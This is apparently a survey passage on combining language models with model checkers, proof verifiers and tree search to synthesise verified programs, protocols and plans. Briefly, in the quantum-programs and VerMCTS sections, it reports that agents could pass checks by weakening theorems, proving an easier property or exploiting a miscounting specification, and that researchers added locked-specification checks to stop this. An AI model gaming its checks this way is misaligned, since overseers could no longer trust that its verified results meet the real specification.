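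In leader election, for instance, processes arranged in a ring must find the one with the highest value, so a case consists of a ring size and an arrangement of values. The method found a working solution, though not the most efficient one. Katz and Peled also applied it to the α-core protocol, a published method for coordinating processes in joint interactions. Here each case was an arrangement of processes and interactions, represented as code so that the system could mutate it. The search found an arrangement that exposed an error in the protocol, and then a repair that changed one line, the condition for reducing a counter. The repaired protocol passed the cases the search had collected, which is evidence but not proof that it is correct.

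For programs without loops, Katz and Peled replaced the model checker with the solver Z3, which can check every input of a fixed width. This gives each candidate one of three grades: wrong on every input, right on some, or right on all. Stored counterexamples provide finer grades, because a candidate can pass some of them and fail others. In one test, the system had to write a program that averages two whole numbers and rounds down. Its first program added the numbers and halved the sum, which failed on large numbers because the sum overflowed. The second halved each number before adding, which failed when both were odd. The third was correct for all inputs.

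### Checking unfinished programs

In all of these systems, the generator writes a whole program before the checker runs, so an error on the second line wastes the work on everything after it. *VerMCTS* (Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, 2024) instead runs a verifier while a language model is still writing the program. It uses Dafny, a programming language whose verifier tries to prove that code meets its written specification, and Coq, a system that checks proofs step by step. Both work by proof rather than model checking, but their verdicts raise the same difficulty for a search.

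VerMCTS is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. The root of the tree is the user's request, and each node below it adds a piece of program: one or more lines of Dafny, or one or more commands in Coq. The search repeatedly walks down the tree, at each step choosing the child with the highest value of

> average score so far + *p* · *c* · √(log *N*<sub>parent</sub> / *N*)

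where *N* is the number of visits to the child and *N*<sub>parent</sub> the number of visits to the node above it. The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried, and *c* sets how strongly. For ordinary nodes, *p* is 1. At the end of the walk, the following happens:

1. The language model writes the next piece of the program.
2. The verifier returns −1 if it finds an error, +1 if everything so far is acceptable, and 0 if the text is too incomplete to judge.
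3. If the result is 0, the model writes another piece and the verifier tries again, up to a set limit.
4. If the result is −1, the search discards the new text. If it is +1, the search adds the text to the tree as a new node, or stops if the program is complete.
5. The search includes the score in the averages of all the nodes on the path back to the root.

Each node also has a "widen" child, which starts with a score of 0 and a lower *p*. When the search chooses it, the language model writes another continuation from the same point, so the search can leave a branch that keeps failing.

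A score of −1 is more informative than a +1. Adding text to the end of a program cannot remove an error that is already there, so a −1 rules out every continuation, while a +1 shows only that no error has been found yet. Brandfonbrener and colleagues state this as an inequality: a node's score is at least as high as the expected value of the best result reachable after the next piece, counting an accepted program as 1 and a rejected one as −1. The search is therefore optimistic, which they suspect helps it to explore deeply. Their proof does not cover the case where the text still cannot be judged at the limit. The algorithm returns −1 then too, although no error has been found.

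How soon an error shows up depends on the language. In Dafny, the opening line of a data type scores 0, and adding its first case raises the score to +1. In one of the paper's examples, the model then starts a function with a clause that does not belong there. The verifier cannot confirm the error until the function is finished, so the model writes the remaining lines of a function that will fail. Coq gives a verdict after every command, but it can accept a command that does not help complete a long proof.

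Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested VerMCTS on 15 problems, nine in Dafny and six in Coq, using an open-weight model with 34 billion parameters. A typical problem asked for a function that removes additions of zero from arithmetic expressions, with a proof that the value never changes. They measured how often each method succeeded within 5,000 generated tokens, the short pieces of text a language model produces. VerMCTS beat repeated sampling of whole programs by about 30 percentage points. Its success rate was four times as high in Dafny, and repeated sampling never succeeded in Coq. A tree search that finished each program before consulting the verifier came second, so checking early helped beyond the benefit of the tree search itself. One Dafny problem and three Coq problems went unsolved by every method.

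The test was small, and the researchers tuned every method's settings on one of its problems. They guarded against a model proving an easier property than the one requested by adding a hidden statement that verifies only if the model has proved the right property. But for one of the two properties of list reversal, the published check is an empty placeholder.

Giving the model the verifier's error messages and letting it try again was the worst-performing method in 2024, but stronger models do better with it. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, tested an agent that writes verified code in the proof language Lean, revises it over repeated attempts and can search Lean's mathematics library. With up to 50 model calls per task, GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of 423 tasks. Yao also built two tree searches, one that branches on unfinished proofs and one that branches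 on an agent's whole working context, and found only "selective advantages" over the plain agent. The benchmark was nearly saturated, so there was little room to measure any improvement from a better search.

Other work on Dafny focuses more on dividing up the task. *Dissect-and-Restore* (2025) presents Prometheus, which splits code and proofs into smaller parts and combines language models with proof search and program repair. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a ten-step workflow in which the coding agent Claude Code writes specifications, programs and proofs, and uses measurements from the verifier to find and restructure the slow parts of a proof. These measurements add information to the verdict, since slow and fast proofs both pass.

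### Learning a protocol as a game

VerMCTS does no training. *Learning Provably Correct Distributed Protocols Without Human Knowledge* (Hui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents GGMS (Guided Global Monte Carlo Tree Search), which trains a neural network to design protocols and uses an exhaustive check to decide when the network has succeeded.

One of its tasks was consensus, in which several processes each propose 0 or 1 and must all decide on the same value. If they all propose the same value, they must choose that one. This is hard because a process can crash partway through a broadcast, so that only some of the others receive its last message. After that, all its messages are lost.

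The candidate is a transition table that every process runs. In each round, a process broadcasts its current state, looks up the states it has received in the table, using a special entry for any lost message, and moves to a new state. Its new state in the last round is its decision. A person supplies the starting states, the possible decisions, the correctness properties, and the numbers of processes, rounds, crashes and internal states. The internal states have no meaning at the start, so the search has to find a use for them.

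Even a small protocol has too many possible tables to test one by one. Hui and colleagues count 54 inputs for three processes and three rounds. In each round, a process's own state has two possible values, and each of the two messages from other processes has three possibilities, since it can carry either value or be lost. Over three rounds, this gives 3 × 2 × 3² = 54 inputs. Each input can lead to either of two new states, so there are 2⁵⁴ tables, or about 18 quadrillion. A checker that tested a million tables every second would need more than 500 years to test them all.

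GGMS treats the design of the table as a game. The adversary picks the proposals and the lost messages, and the protocol player picks the transitions. Each simulated execution ends with a reward of +1 if the properties hold and −1 if they do not. Because it lasts only a few rounds, the search can always play to the end, so GGMS does not need the predictions of who will win that guided the search in AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system. The network in GGMS is a transformer, which gives a probability to each possible transition. During the search, the protocol player chooses the transition *a* from situation *s* with the highest value of

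> *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √(Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *N*(*s*, *b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

Here *Q* is the average reward after that transition, *P* is the network's probability for it, and *N* counts how often the search has tried a transition. The network then learns to predict the transitions that the search favored. This prediction task has a usable gradient, so training never has to differentiate the verdict. When the finished protocol runs, each process takes the network's most probable transition, since separate processes cannot access the search records.

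### When correct protocols mix

Tree search alone often failed, mainly because of what Hui and colleagues call superposition. A task usually has several correct protocols, and the network can learn transitions from different ones that do not work together.

One cause is that the internal states, *a* and *b*, are interchangeable. A protocol can move to *a* and later decide 0 if every process proposes 0, and it can also move to *a* and later decide 1 if every process proposes 1. Each solution earns a reward of +1 in its own scenario, but a single table cannot contain both, because a process that receives only *a* in the next round cannot tell whether the processes proposed 0 or 1.

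The other cause is that the specification allows more than one correct choice. Suppose three processes propose 0, 0 and 1, and the first crashes so that its message reaches the second process but not the third. The second receives (0, 0, 1) and the third receives (lost, 0, 1). Both processes can move to internal state *a* or both can move to *b*, but they must move to the same one. In other scenarios, only one of these two inputs occurs, and then either choice earns the full reward. Rewards averaged over many scenarios can lead the network to prefer *a* for one input and *b* for the other, which breaks the protocol in the scenario where both occur. More training helps little, because the rewards in each scenario are already correct.

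GGMS deals with this by committing to one choice and working out the consequences:

1. The system simulates 100 scenarios and looks for inputs where the probabilities of two new states are both above 0.2 and within 0.1 of each other.
2. It freezes one of these inputs to a single new state, preferring late rounds and inputs with few lost messages. The search may no longer vary that transition.
3. Training continues, so that related transitions can adapt to the frozen one. GGMS waits five sets of 100 scenarios before freezing another.
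4. If the search finds no way to satisfy the properties in some scenario, and a frozen transition took part, the system goes back to the latest such transition and tries another value. Once it has tried every value, it goes back to an earlier one.

GGMS speeds this up in two more ways. It starts by freezing all the transitions along one simulated execution, which immediately gives the internal states a meaning. It also trains on easy scenarios first, in which the proposals leave only one acceptable decision and messages are lost only in the last round. Once the network handles all of these correctly, GGMS allows losses in the last two rounds, then the last three, and so on back to the first. Finally, it allows any proposals.

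After each set of 100 scenarios, a verifier tries every combination of proposals and lost messages that the current stage allows. If any combinations break the protocol, GGMS draws each new training scenario from these counterexamples with a probability of 70%, and otherwise picks a scenario at random. This is a much weaker use of a counterexample than a pruning constraint. It makes the failure more likely to come up in training, but the network can still propose the same table again, because only the freezing and backtracking rule anything out.

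Hui and colleagues prove that GGMS eventually finds a correct protocol if one exists for the chosen numbers of processes, rounds, crashes and internal states, and if the system backtracks only when the frozen transitions exclude every correct protocol. The proof works because there are finitely many tables, so a depth-first search eventually gets through them all. Plain enumeration offers the same guarantee, so the theorem shows that learning preserves it, but not that learning makes the search faster. GGMS meets the second condition by searching all the relevant possibilities within a scenario, which Hui and colleagues say scales poorly.

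A second theorem covers the transitions frozen at the start. If that execution has only one acceptable decision, and the system freezes only one transition per process in each round, some correct protocol still agrees with all of them. The proof takes any correct protocol and swaps the names of its internal states, round by round, until the protocol matches the frozen transitions.

### What GGMS found

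Hui and colleagues tested GGMS on consensus and on atomic commit, in which processes vote to commit or abort a transaction. If any process votes to abort, all must abort. If all vote to commit and no message is lost, all must commit. The researchers ran each method ten times per setting, with a time limit of one day for two processes, two days for three and four days for four. The number of rounds was always one more than the number of crashes.

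| Task | Processes | Crashes allowed | Tree search alone | With freezing | Full GGMS | GGMS average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic commit | 2 | 1 | 50% | 60% | 100% | 15 |
| Atomic commit | 3 | 2 | 0% | 40% | 60% | 813 |
| Atomic commit | 4 | 1 | 10% | 20% | 100% | 413 |
| Atomic commit | 4 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 70% | 754 |
| Consensus | 2 | 1 | 90% | 90% | 100% | 8 |
| Consensus | 3 | 2 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 118 |
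| Consensus | 4 | 1 | 80% | 70% | 100% | 268 |
| Consensus | 4 | 2 | 30% | 40% | 90% | 717 |
| Consensus | 4 | 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3,358 |

Freezing alone helped only a little, because undoing a wrong choice took a long time. Most of the gain came from adding the frozen starting execution and the staged training. The zeros in the largest settings need to be read with care, because Hui and colleagues stopped testing the simpler methods on larger settings once their success rates were low. The times cover only successful runs. In the largest setting, with four processes and three crashes, GGMS averaged about 56 hours, and its slowest run finished about an hour before the four-day limit. With a simpler network, success at three-process consensus fell from 100% to 20%.

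For consensus, GGMS arrived at protocols similar to FloodSet, a textbook algorithm. In FloodSet, each process keeps a set of all the proposals it has seen and broadcasts the set in every round. If at most *f* processes can crash, at least one of *f* + 1 rounds has no crash. In that round all the surviving processes receive the same sets, so their own sets match from then on, and they reach the same decision by each choosing the smallest value.

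For atomic commit, GGMS found a protocol that Hui and colleagues believe to be new. The version for one crash has two rounds:

- In round 1, a process moves to state *a* if it receives every vote and all of them are to commit. Otherwise it moves to *b*.
- In round 2, it ignores lost messages. It commits if every state it receives is *a*, and otherwise aborts.

It works because the crash can happen in only one of the two rounds. If a process crashes in round 1, the survivors may be in different states, but they all receive the same messages in round 2 and so make the same decision. If a process crashes in round 2, all the processes are already in the same state because they received the same votes in round 1, so a missing message doesn't affect the decision.

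The results hold only within a narrow model. Processes work in synchronous rounds, so a message arrives by the end of its round or not at all. Each process sends the same message to everyone and decides only in the last round. A faulty process can crash but cannot send false messages. Well-known commit protocols, such as two-phase commit, are designed for networks without these timing guarantees, which may be why nobody had published this simple one. Each verdict also covers only a fixed number of processes. Hui and colleagues expect that GGMS could reach eight to ten processes for some protocols, but probably not 100. They suggest that people could study the small solutions, generalise them and prove the general version.

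Hui and colleagues also gave both tasks to GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Both models immediately answered the consensus task with FloodSet. On atomic commit, each model sometimes produced a correct protocol on the first attempt and sometimes needed a person to find counterexamples.

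## What changes when a language model writes the candidates?

A language model's training data include many published algorithms, so its first candidate is often close to correct. Enumerators and evolutionary searches start without that knowledge. But a language model samples each answer from a probability distribution, so it can propose the same wrong candidate repeatedly, which PolySemist never does.

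The simplest way to add a checker is repeated sampling. The model gets the same prompt every time, and the checker discards the failures. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of being correct, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

> 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If *p* is 5%, at least one of twenty attempts succeeds about 64% of the time. If *p* is close to zero, no realistic number of attempts will help.

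Repair is meant to raise *p* by putting the failed candidate and its counterexample into the next prompt. In the lock example, the two-step run shows that the lock is still 0 after the first process enters, so a model might make `g` return 1. But unlike a pruning constraint, the counterexample is only text in the prompt, so the next candidate may contain the same fault.

### Language models against symbolic tools

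In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf and colleagues tested language models without any repair. They compared GPT-5 and the open model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B with a leading symbolic tool for each of four kinds of synthesis. Each tool had ten minutes per task, or fifteen for recursive functions. Qwen could make as many attempts as fitted into that time, while GPT-5 had one.

| Task | Number of tasks | Solved by symbolic tool | Solved by GPT-5 | Solved by Qwen |
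|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the holes in a TLA+ protocol | 171 | 140 (PolySemist) | 136 | 102 |
| Build a controller from temporal logic | 433 | 396 (ltlsynt) | 229 | 50 |
| Write an expression within a grammar | 148 | 137 (cvc5) | 143 | 96 |
| Write a recursive function | 42 | 41 (Cataclyst) | 41 | 39 |

With one attempt per task, GPT-5 solved nearly as many of the TLA+ tasks as PolySemist. PolySemist solved 16 tasks that neither language model did, the models solved 17 that PolySemist did not, and the three together solved 157. Egolf and colleagues suggest running both kinds of tool in parallel. TLC found counterexamples for 33 of GPT-5's 35 failures. In the other two, GPT-5 reached its output limit or produced a correct answer too late.

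Qwen's results show how quickly repeated sampling can stop producing new programs. On at least half of the tasks it solved, its first answer was correct. On the tasks it failed, it typically made about 200 attempts. Of its 16,824 answers, only 7,326 were distinct within their task. The repetition was worse on recursive functions, where Qwen answered one task 516 times with only two different programs. Egolf and colleagues saved time by not rechecking answers that had already failed, but they did not show Qwen its earlier answers or ask for a different one.

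The average times for successful runs are misleading. Qwen took 35 seconds per solved TLA+ task and PolySemist took 71, but Qwen also spent ten minutes on each of its 69 failures. Including failed runs, Qwen used about 45,000 seconds to solve 102 tasks, and PolySemist used about 28,500 to solve 140.

Qwen failed in 5,063 answers because it used expressions that the task's grammar did not allow, regardless of how the protocol behaved. GPT-5 always kept to the grammar. When Egolf and colleagues removed this requirement and left the grammar out of the prompt, GPT-5 solved 149 tasks and Qwen solved 133. PolySemist, which solved 140, needs the grammar to generate its candidates. GPT-5 therefore solved its 149 tasks under easier conditions, although a user who only wants a working protocol may not care about the grammar.

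The temporal-logic tasks produced the widest gap. Each asked for a finite-state controller whose outputs meet a set of requirements whatever inputs arrive. GPT-5 solved 229 tasks when it wrote in SMV, the input language of the model checker nuXmv, but only 150 when it wrote in AIGER, a format that lists individual logic gates by number. In AIGER, 145 of its answers had syntax errors. nuXmv confirmed 354 of ltlsynt's answers, compared with GPT-5's 229 in SMV. The checker ran out of time on another 42 of ltlsynt's answers, which Egolf and colleagues counted as correct because ltlsynt's method guarantees correctness, and on 41 of GPT-5's SMV answers, which they counted as failures.

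A controller that gets stuck has no infinite runs, so it vacuously satisfies any requirement on infinite runs. Egolf and colleagues therefore set nuXmv to reject such controllers in the SMV checks.

### Unequal hardware and missing feedback

Egolf and colleagues had no practical way to give every tool the same amount of computation, as a fair comparison would. The symbolic tools ran on ordinary processors, Qwen ran on a much more powerful graphics processor, and OpenAI does not disclose the hardware behind GPT-5. Equal time limits therefore gave the language models more computation, which makes the symbolic tools' speed more impressive. On temporal logic, ltlsynt averaged 4.6 seconds per solved task, while GPT-5 with SMV averaged 107 seconds.

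Other choices put the models at a disadvantage. GPT-5 had one attempt at medium reasoning effort, with a limit of 16,384 output tokens. It hit that limit on 72 of the temporal-logic tasks in SMV, where a higher limit might have produced an answer. On the TLA+ tasks, though, the models may have had help from their training data, which could include the widely available descriptions of protocols such as two-phase commit and Raft.

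The missing feedback matters most for judging a search with a checker inside it. PolySemist learns from every counterexample, but the Qwen loop used TLC only to decide when to stop. Egolf and colleagues chose this design to find out what language models could do on their own. Their results therefore compare a complete counterexample-guided loop with a generator followed by a filter, and do not show how well a language model would do with the same counterexamples.

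### Newer models on temporal logic

*Natural Synthesis* (2026) reports a very different result for temporal logic. It tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on all 1,586 tasks from the 2025 reactive synthesis competition, from which Egolf and colleagues took their 433 tasks. One task is to produce a circuit that receives signals from 27 clients and turns on an output only after every client has signaled since the output was last on.

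The language models wrote circuits in Verilog, a hardware description language. When no circuit could meet a specification, the model had to write a strategy for the environment that defeats every circuit. The model checker nuXmv checked both kinds of answer. If it found a violation, the language model received the counterexample and tried again.

| Tool | First attempt | After one round of counterexamples | After two rounds |
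|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |
| ltlsynt, the competition winner | 1,297 | – | – |

GPT-5.5 beat the winning symbolic tool before seeing any counterexamples. Reasoning made the largest difference. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 solved only 123 tasks, and the number solved rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens. Verilog may also have helped, since it can describe a 27-client circuit in a few lines. After seeing counterexamples, GPT-5.5 solved 75 more tasks and Gemini solved 162 more, though a second attempt without a counterexample would probably have solved some of these too.

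The computing resources were again unequal. Competition tools had an hour and 160 gigabytes of memory per task, while the language models ran at their highest reasoning settings on their providers' hardware. Even so, Egolf and colleagues' finding that ltlsynt was far ahead of language models no longer holds for the strongest ones.

The improvement does not extend to every kind of protocol. *Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on writing variants of a communication protocol that can safely replace the original. GPT-5.5 produced variants for only 18% of the protocols, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, for 4%. Most of the variants these two models produced were valid, so a model can have a high pass rate on the answers it gives while finding none for most tasks. Models fine-tuned for this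 task covered many more protocols.

### A counterexample or a fresh attempt?

How much a failed check helps depends on what the model learns from it. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) measured this with questions about what a machine must do in a given situation. A solver checked each answer against a formal model of the requirements. Only the feedback after a wrong answer varied:

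| Feedback after a wrong answer | Answers the solver accepted in the end |
|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| A general message that the answer was wrong | 58.5% |
| The requirements it violated | 80.0% |
| The violated requirements and a concrete counterexample | 98.5% |

The pass-or-fail verdict alone barely helped here, while the counterexample added 18.5 percentage points beyond telling the model which requirements it had violated. These questions had short answers, however, and a counterexample may help less when the fault could be anywhere in a long program. Cao and colleagues' 44 failed attempts at an invariant, described earlier, are an example.

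Better feedback can improve repair, but starting again may still work as well or better. A fresh attempt also has a chance of success, and it avoids a long prompt full of failed code. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) cites earlier work in which independent attempts matched repair when both had the same budget. It also tested two models that write Lean proofs, comparing correct error messages with wrong ones. Over a sequence of repairs, Qwen3.6-27B did better with the correct messages, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B did not. This shows that Qwen used the content of the messages, but a model that does so can still waste attempts on a candidate it should have abandoned.

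Stronger models seem to gain more from feedback. In *AlgoVeri* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash kept improving its verified programs over many rounds of feedback in Dafny and in Verus, a verifier for Rust. The open model GPT-OSS-120B fixed simple syntax errors but gained little after the fourth round. Its repairs did no better than fresh attempts and often made the program worse.

How much verifier feedback helps also depends on the task. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) compared feedback with independent restarts under the same limit on attempts. On randomly generated grids, feedback increased the share of test cases with a verified plan by about 14 percentage points. On other groups of tasks, restarts closed most of the gap between a single attempt and the full method. A search could reasonably use both, repairing a candidate while the counterexamples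 lead to progress and restarting when progress stops.

### Repairing protocols for teams of agents

*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses TLC's counterexamples to repair protocols for teams of language-model agents. Like processes in a distributed system, two agents may wait for each other forever, or one may finish before another has sent its last message.

TraceFix starts from a task description in English and uses Claude Opus 4.6 to design the protocol:

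1. The model lists the agents, the resources they share and the channels through which they can send messages. It also lists the kinds of message that each channel can carry.
2. It writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a notation that looks like ordinary code and translates automatically into TLA+. Where an agent has a choice, such as approving a draft or asking for changes, the code includes both options.
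3. TLC explores every order of events and every choice within set limits. By default, a channel can hold at most three waiting messages, and exceeding this counts as a violation.
4. If TLC finds a violation, the model revises the steps using the counterexample, and TLC checks the protocol again.

TLC checks these safety properties: no two agents hold the same lock, no deadlock is possible, and the agents have released all their locks and read all their messages by the end.

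One of the harder tasks involved seven agents writing a survey paper. In the first protocol, a data analyst handled one request from each researcher and then stopped. TLC found a 97-step run in which the reviewer asked a researcher for changes, and the researcher sent the analyst another request. The analyst had already stopped, so the researcher waited forever, the reviewer waited for the researcher, and the editor waited for the reviewer. In the repaired protocol, the analyst keeps taking requests until every researcher has finished. After a second repair fixed a similar fault in the reviewer's steps, TLC explored 7.7 million states and found no violation.

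All 48 protocols eventually passed. Thirty (62.5%) passed at the first attempt, and none needed more than four repairs. The first-attempt rate fell from 14 of 16 on easy tasks to 4 of 16 on hard ones. The nine tasks that used only locks all passed at the first attempt, probably because taking locks in a fixed order is a well-known solution. The difficulty came from messages, especially when agents could retry or take different branches. Deadlocks accounted for 20 of the 29 repairs.

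Xia and colleagues did not compare repair with fresh attempts, so their results do not show how many of the 18 initial failures fresh attempts would have fixed. They also designed the tasks themselves. Five repairs followed checks that ran out of time, and these repairs lowered the limit on waiting messages or simplified how agents retry in the model. In a later test of one of the hardest tasks, TLC could not finish within five minutes at the default limit, so that task's pass applies to a smaller or simpler model than most of the other passes do.

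### Why verified protocols still failed at run time

After a protocol passes, TraceFix puts each agent's PlusCal steps into its prompt. A monitor then blocks any message or lock request that the agent is never allowed to make. Xia and colleagues tested the value of the repairs by running 15 tasks with protocols that had failed TLC's check and again with versions that had passed. Deadlock or livelock, in which agents stay busy without making progress, fell from 42 of 135 runs (31.1%) to 19 of 135 (14.1%). Average completion rose from 72.6% to 82.1%, and the benefit was greatest when the researchers made some of the agents' tools fail.

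The remaining failures have several possible causes. TLC checked a program that carries out its steps in order. At run time, the agent is a language model with that program in its prompt, so it can skip a step or take two locks in the wrong order. The monitor would allow both lock requests because the protocol permits the agent to use both locks at some point. Xia and colleagues suggest having the monitor also track each agent's current step.

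TLC also never ruled out livelock, because it checked no liveness properties. Xia and colleagues left these out because some endless loops are legitimate, such as when a reviewer keeps rejecting a draft. Where they simplified a model after a timeout, the simplified model could omit behavior that the original task needed. Passing TLC helped less consistently on those tasks.

A larger experiment compared four ways of running the agents on all 48 tasks. The results below are for GPT-5-mini, with 432 runs per row.

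| How the agents ran | Runs that met every objective | Runs with deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Verified steps in prompts, with the monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Verified steps in prompts, without monitoring of channels and locks | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator controlled all messages and locks | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| A shared chat room with no protocol | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediator had the fewest deadlocks but left many tasks unfinished because it could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. Enforcing the exact order of steps could also leave tasks unfinished unless the protocol covers such failures.

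A violation that TLC finds in the model can also matter even if the predicted failure never occurs when the program runs. In one software task, the rejected protocol let a developer and a build agent each hold a lock that the other needed. None of its nine runs deadlocked, but when Xia and colleagues introduced two tool failures, the agents completed an average of 70.8% of their objectives, compared with 100% under the repaired protocol.

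### Checking a property instead of a score

In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) used counterexamples to reduce the number of programs a language model has to write. A planning task, such as moving blocks one at a time to build particular stacks, consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of possible actions. For each type of task, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a heuristic, which is a Python function that estimates how far any state is from the goal. A method called hill climbing then moves from state to state, always choosing one with a lower estimate, and gets stuck if there isn't one.

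Hill climbing cannot get stuck if the heuristic is "direct", meaning that every state it can reach by lowering the estimate is either a goal or has a next state with a lower estimate, and none is a dead end. The checker follows all such paths from the starting state. If it reaches a non-goal state with no improving move, it stops and returns that state, its estimate, and the estimates of all possible next states. The next prompt includes this counterexample and all earlier heuristics with their failures.

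In one example, block 1 sits on block 2, block 3 sits on block 4, and the goal is to swap the two upper blocks. The first heuristic gave this state an estimate of 4. Picking up either upper block raised the estimate to 5, because only then did the function add a penalty for the other block being in the way, so hill climbing was stuck at the start. The final heuristic already accounted for the blocks being in each other's way in the starting state and gave it an estimate of 6, so picking one up lowered the estimate.

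The method needed an average of 3.4 candidates per run. The earlier method generated 25 heuristics, scored each on the training tasks and kept the best. Checking took 10.75 minutes per type of task, compared with a reported 206.25 hours of processor time for the earlier method. This was mainly because the checker could reject a bad candidate as soon as it found one counterexample. On 900 test tasks, most much larger than the training tasks, hill climbing with the new heuristics solved an average of 623. The earlier method solved 573 using a broader search that can back up and try other routes.

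Pereira and colleagues also ran their repair loop with a numerical score in place of the property check. The model received feedback on which task its heuristic had failed and how many states the search had explored. The resulting heuristics solved 412 tasks with hill climbing and 573 with the broader search. Because this test changed both the goal and the feedback, it supports combining the property check with counterexamples but does not show how much the counterexamples contribute on their own.

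The checker's acceptance of a heuristic is much weaker than a proof. The checker examines only the training tasks and passes a task if it finds no counterexample within 30 seconds. Pereira and colleagues call the heuristics "effectively direct" on the test tasks because hill climbing got stuck in only one of 2,700 test runs. But roughly 830 of those runs timed out before finding a plan, and a successful run follows only one path, while the property covers every improving path.

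### Bounded checks and proofs in discovery systems

*From Intents to Algorithms* (Ojaghi, Vilalta and Muñoz, 2026) describes VERA-TN, a system for discovering rules that route traffic through communication networks. It checks performance by running each candidate on a finite set of network scenarios. When a candidate does badly, the system records the requests and links involved. Ojaghi and colleagues call this record a "failure witness" because it describes one poor result and does not come from an exhaustive check.

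The network's safety does not depend on these tests, because a candidate can only rank requests and possible paths. A separate, trusted program assigns the capacity and refuses any path that would overload a link or take too long. Ojaghi and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, this program never breaks those limits, however bad the ranking is.

In VERA-TN's design, a language model writes the ranking rules, but the published experiments instead used evolutionary search to adjust ten numbers in a fixed rule. The evolved rule reached 95.8% of the best possible score for serving high-priority requests, compared with 95.2% for random search with the same budget and 94.0% for a simple rule that serves the highest priority first. The proof about the trusted program would still apply if a language model wrote the rules, but the experiments did not test whether those rules would be better.

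In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) required a full proof for each program, because ordinary computers cannot simulate most large quantum programs to test them. Researchers wrote each specification in Lean, leaving blanks for the program, its resource use, and the proofs that both were correct. Teams of Gemini 4 agents filled in the blanks. An accepted proof covers every input the specification allows, which no set of test cases could do.

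The main measure of a program's resource use was its number of qubits multiplied by its number of T gates, which are resource-intensive operations on error-corrected quantum computers. The agents reduced this product by a factor of 11.8 for a fusion simulation, 8.2 for a simulation of light-driven chemistry and 2.5 for a model of an enzyme that breaks down medicines. For a program that calculates the arcsine function, they reduced it more than 290-fold, mostly before the proof stage. They first used a restricted set of operations that ordinary computers can simulate quickly, which brought the product down from over 108 million to about 415,000. Working with proofs then let them use other operations and reduce it by a further 11%.

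The agents could edit files in their own workspaces, so they could have passed a local check by weakening a theorem or adding a convenient assumption. A separate verifier therefore compared each submission with a locked copy of the specification. This also let teams build on one another's programs without reviewing the code by hand. The verifier could not protect against faults in the specification itself. Some candidates scored better without improving the circuit because of the way a specification counted Toffoli gates, another type of quantum operation, and the researchers had to revise the specification.

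## Can the checker's verdicts train the model that writes the programs?

Repair and repeated sampling don't change a language model's weights, so a fault that TLC finds in one protocol is just as likely to appear in the next. Training the model on TLC's verdicts is meant to make such faults less likely. It could also help the model do better on new tasks, whereas GGMS learned one protocol at a time.

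Three methods are common. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model only on candidates that pass. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) compares better candidates with worse ones. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that scores several candidates for the same task against their average.

### Training on the candidates that pass

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model further on example answers, which makes it more likely to produce similar ones. Here the model writes several candidate programs for each task, and those that pass the checker become the examples.

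*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this method with Verus, a verifier for Rust. One language model invents new specifications, and a second, with 3 billion parameters, tries to solve each one ten times. Training uses at most one verified solution per specification. The next prompt for new specifications includes how hard the earlier ones were, judged by their pass rates.

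The trained model solved 25.3% of the problems in a separate test set on the first attempt, compared with 11.0% for a model trained without the invented specifications. When Wilf and colleagues trained on every solution, whether or not it had passed, the rate fell to 11.3%. The gain therefore depended on the verdicts as well as on the extra training examples.

### Verified plans for robots

An earlier study applied the same idea to robots. Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, asked GPT-4o-mini to write short programs that call functions such as `stop()` and `pedestrian_observed()`. Their tool converted each program into a finite-state automaton, and a model checker tested it against safety rules. One rule was

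> G(pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity)

where G means "always" and X means "in the next step". If the robot sees a pedestrian, it must not drive in the next step. One plan for a right turn stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on without looking again. The checker found a run in which a second pedestrian arrived during the stop.

Long tasks join several plans end to end, and checking the whole chain can be expensive. Yang and colleagues therefore offer a composition theorem. It concludes that a chain of plans satisfies a safety property if two conditions hold:

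- Each plan satisfies the property on its own.
- The joins are safe: if a run has not yet broken the property, adding the last state of one plan and the first state of the next does not break it.

The second condition matters because one plan could end just as a pedestrian appears and the next could begin by driving. But the two conditions are not enough for every safety property. If a robot may send at most one signal, two plans that each send one in the middle both satisfy the rule, and nothing happens at the join, but the chain breaks the rule by sending two. The proof doesn't account for violations that depend on events in both plans. The theorem holds for rules about a single state or two consecutive states, which include all the rules in the study.

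Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 100 plans that had passed the checker, which took less than five minutes on one graphics processor. On new driving tasks, nearly all the fine-tuned model's plans satisfied each of three rules, an improvement of more than 50 percent. Putting a single worked example in the prompt did equally well without any training. The fine-tuned model also wrote plans for two other robots with different rules, and the probability of compliance rose by an average of 30 percent. That test used only 20 plans per task, and the rules were all safety rules, which a robot can satisfy by never moving.

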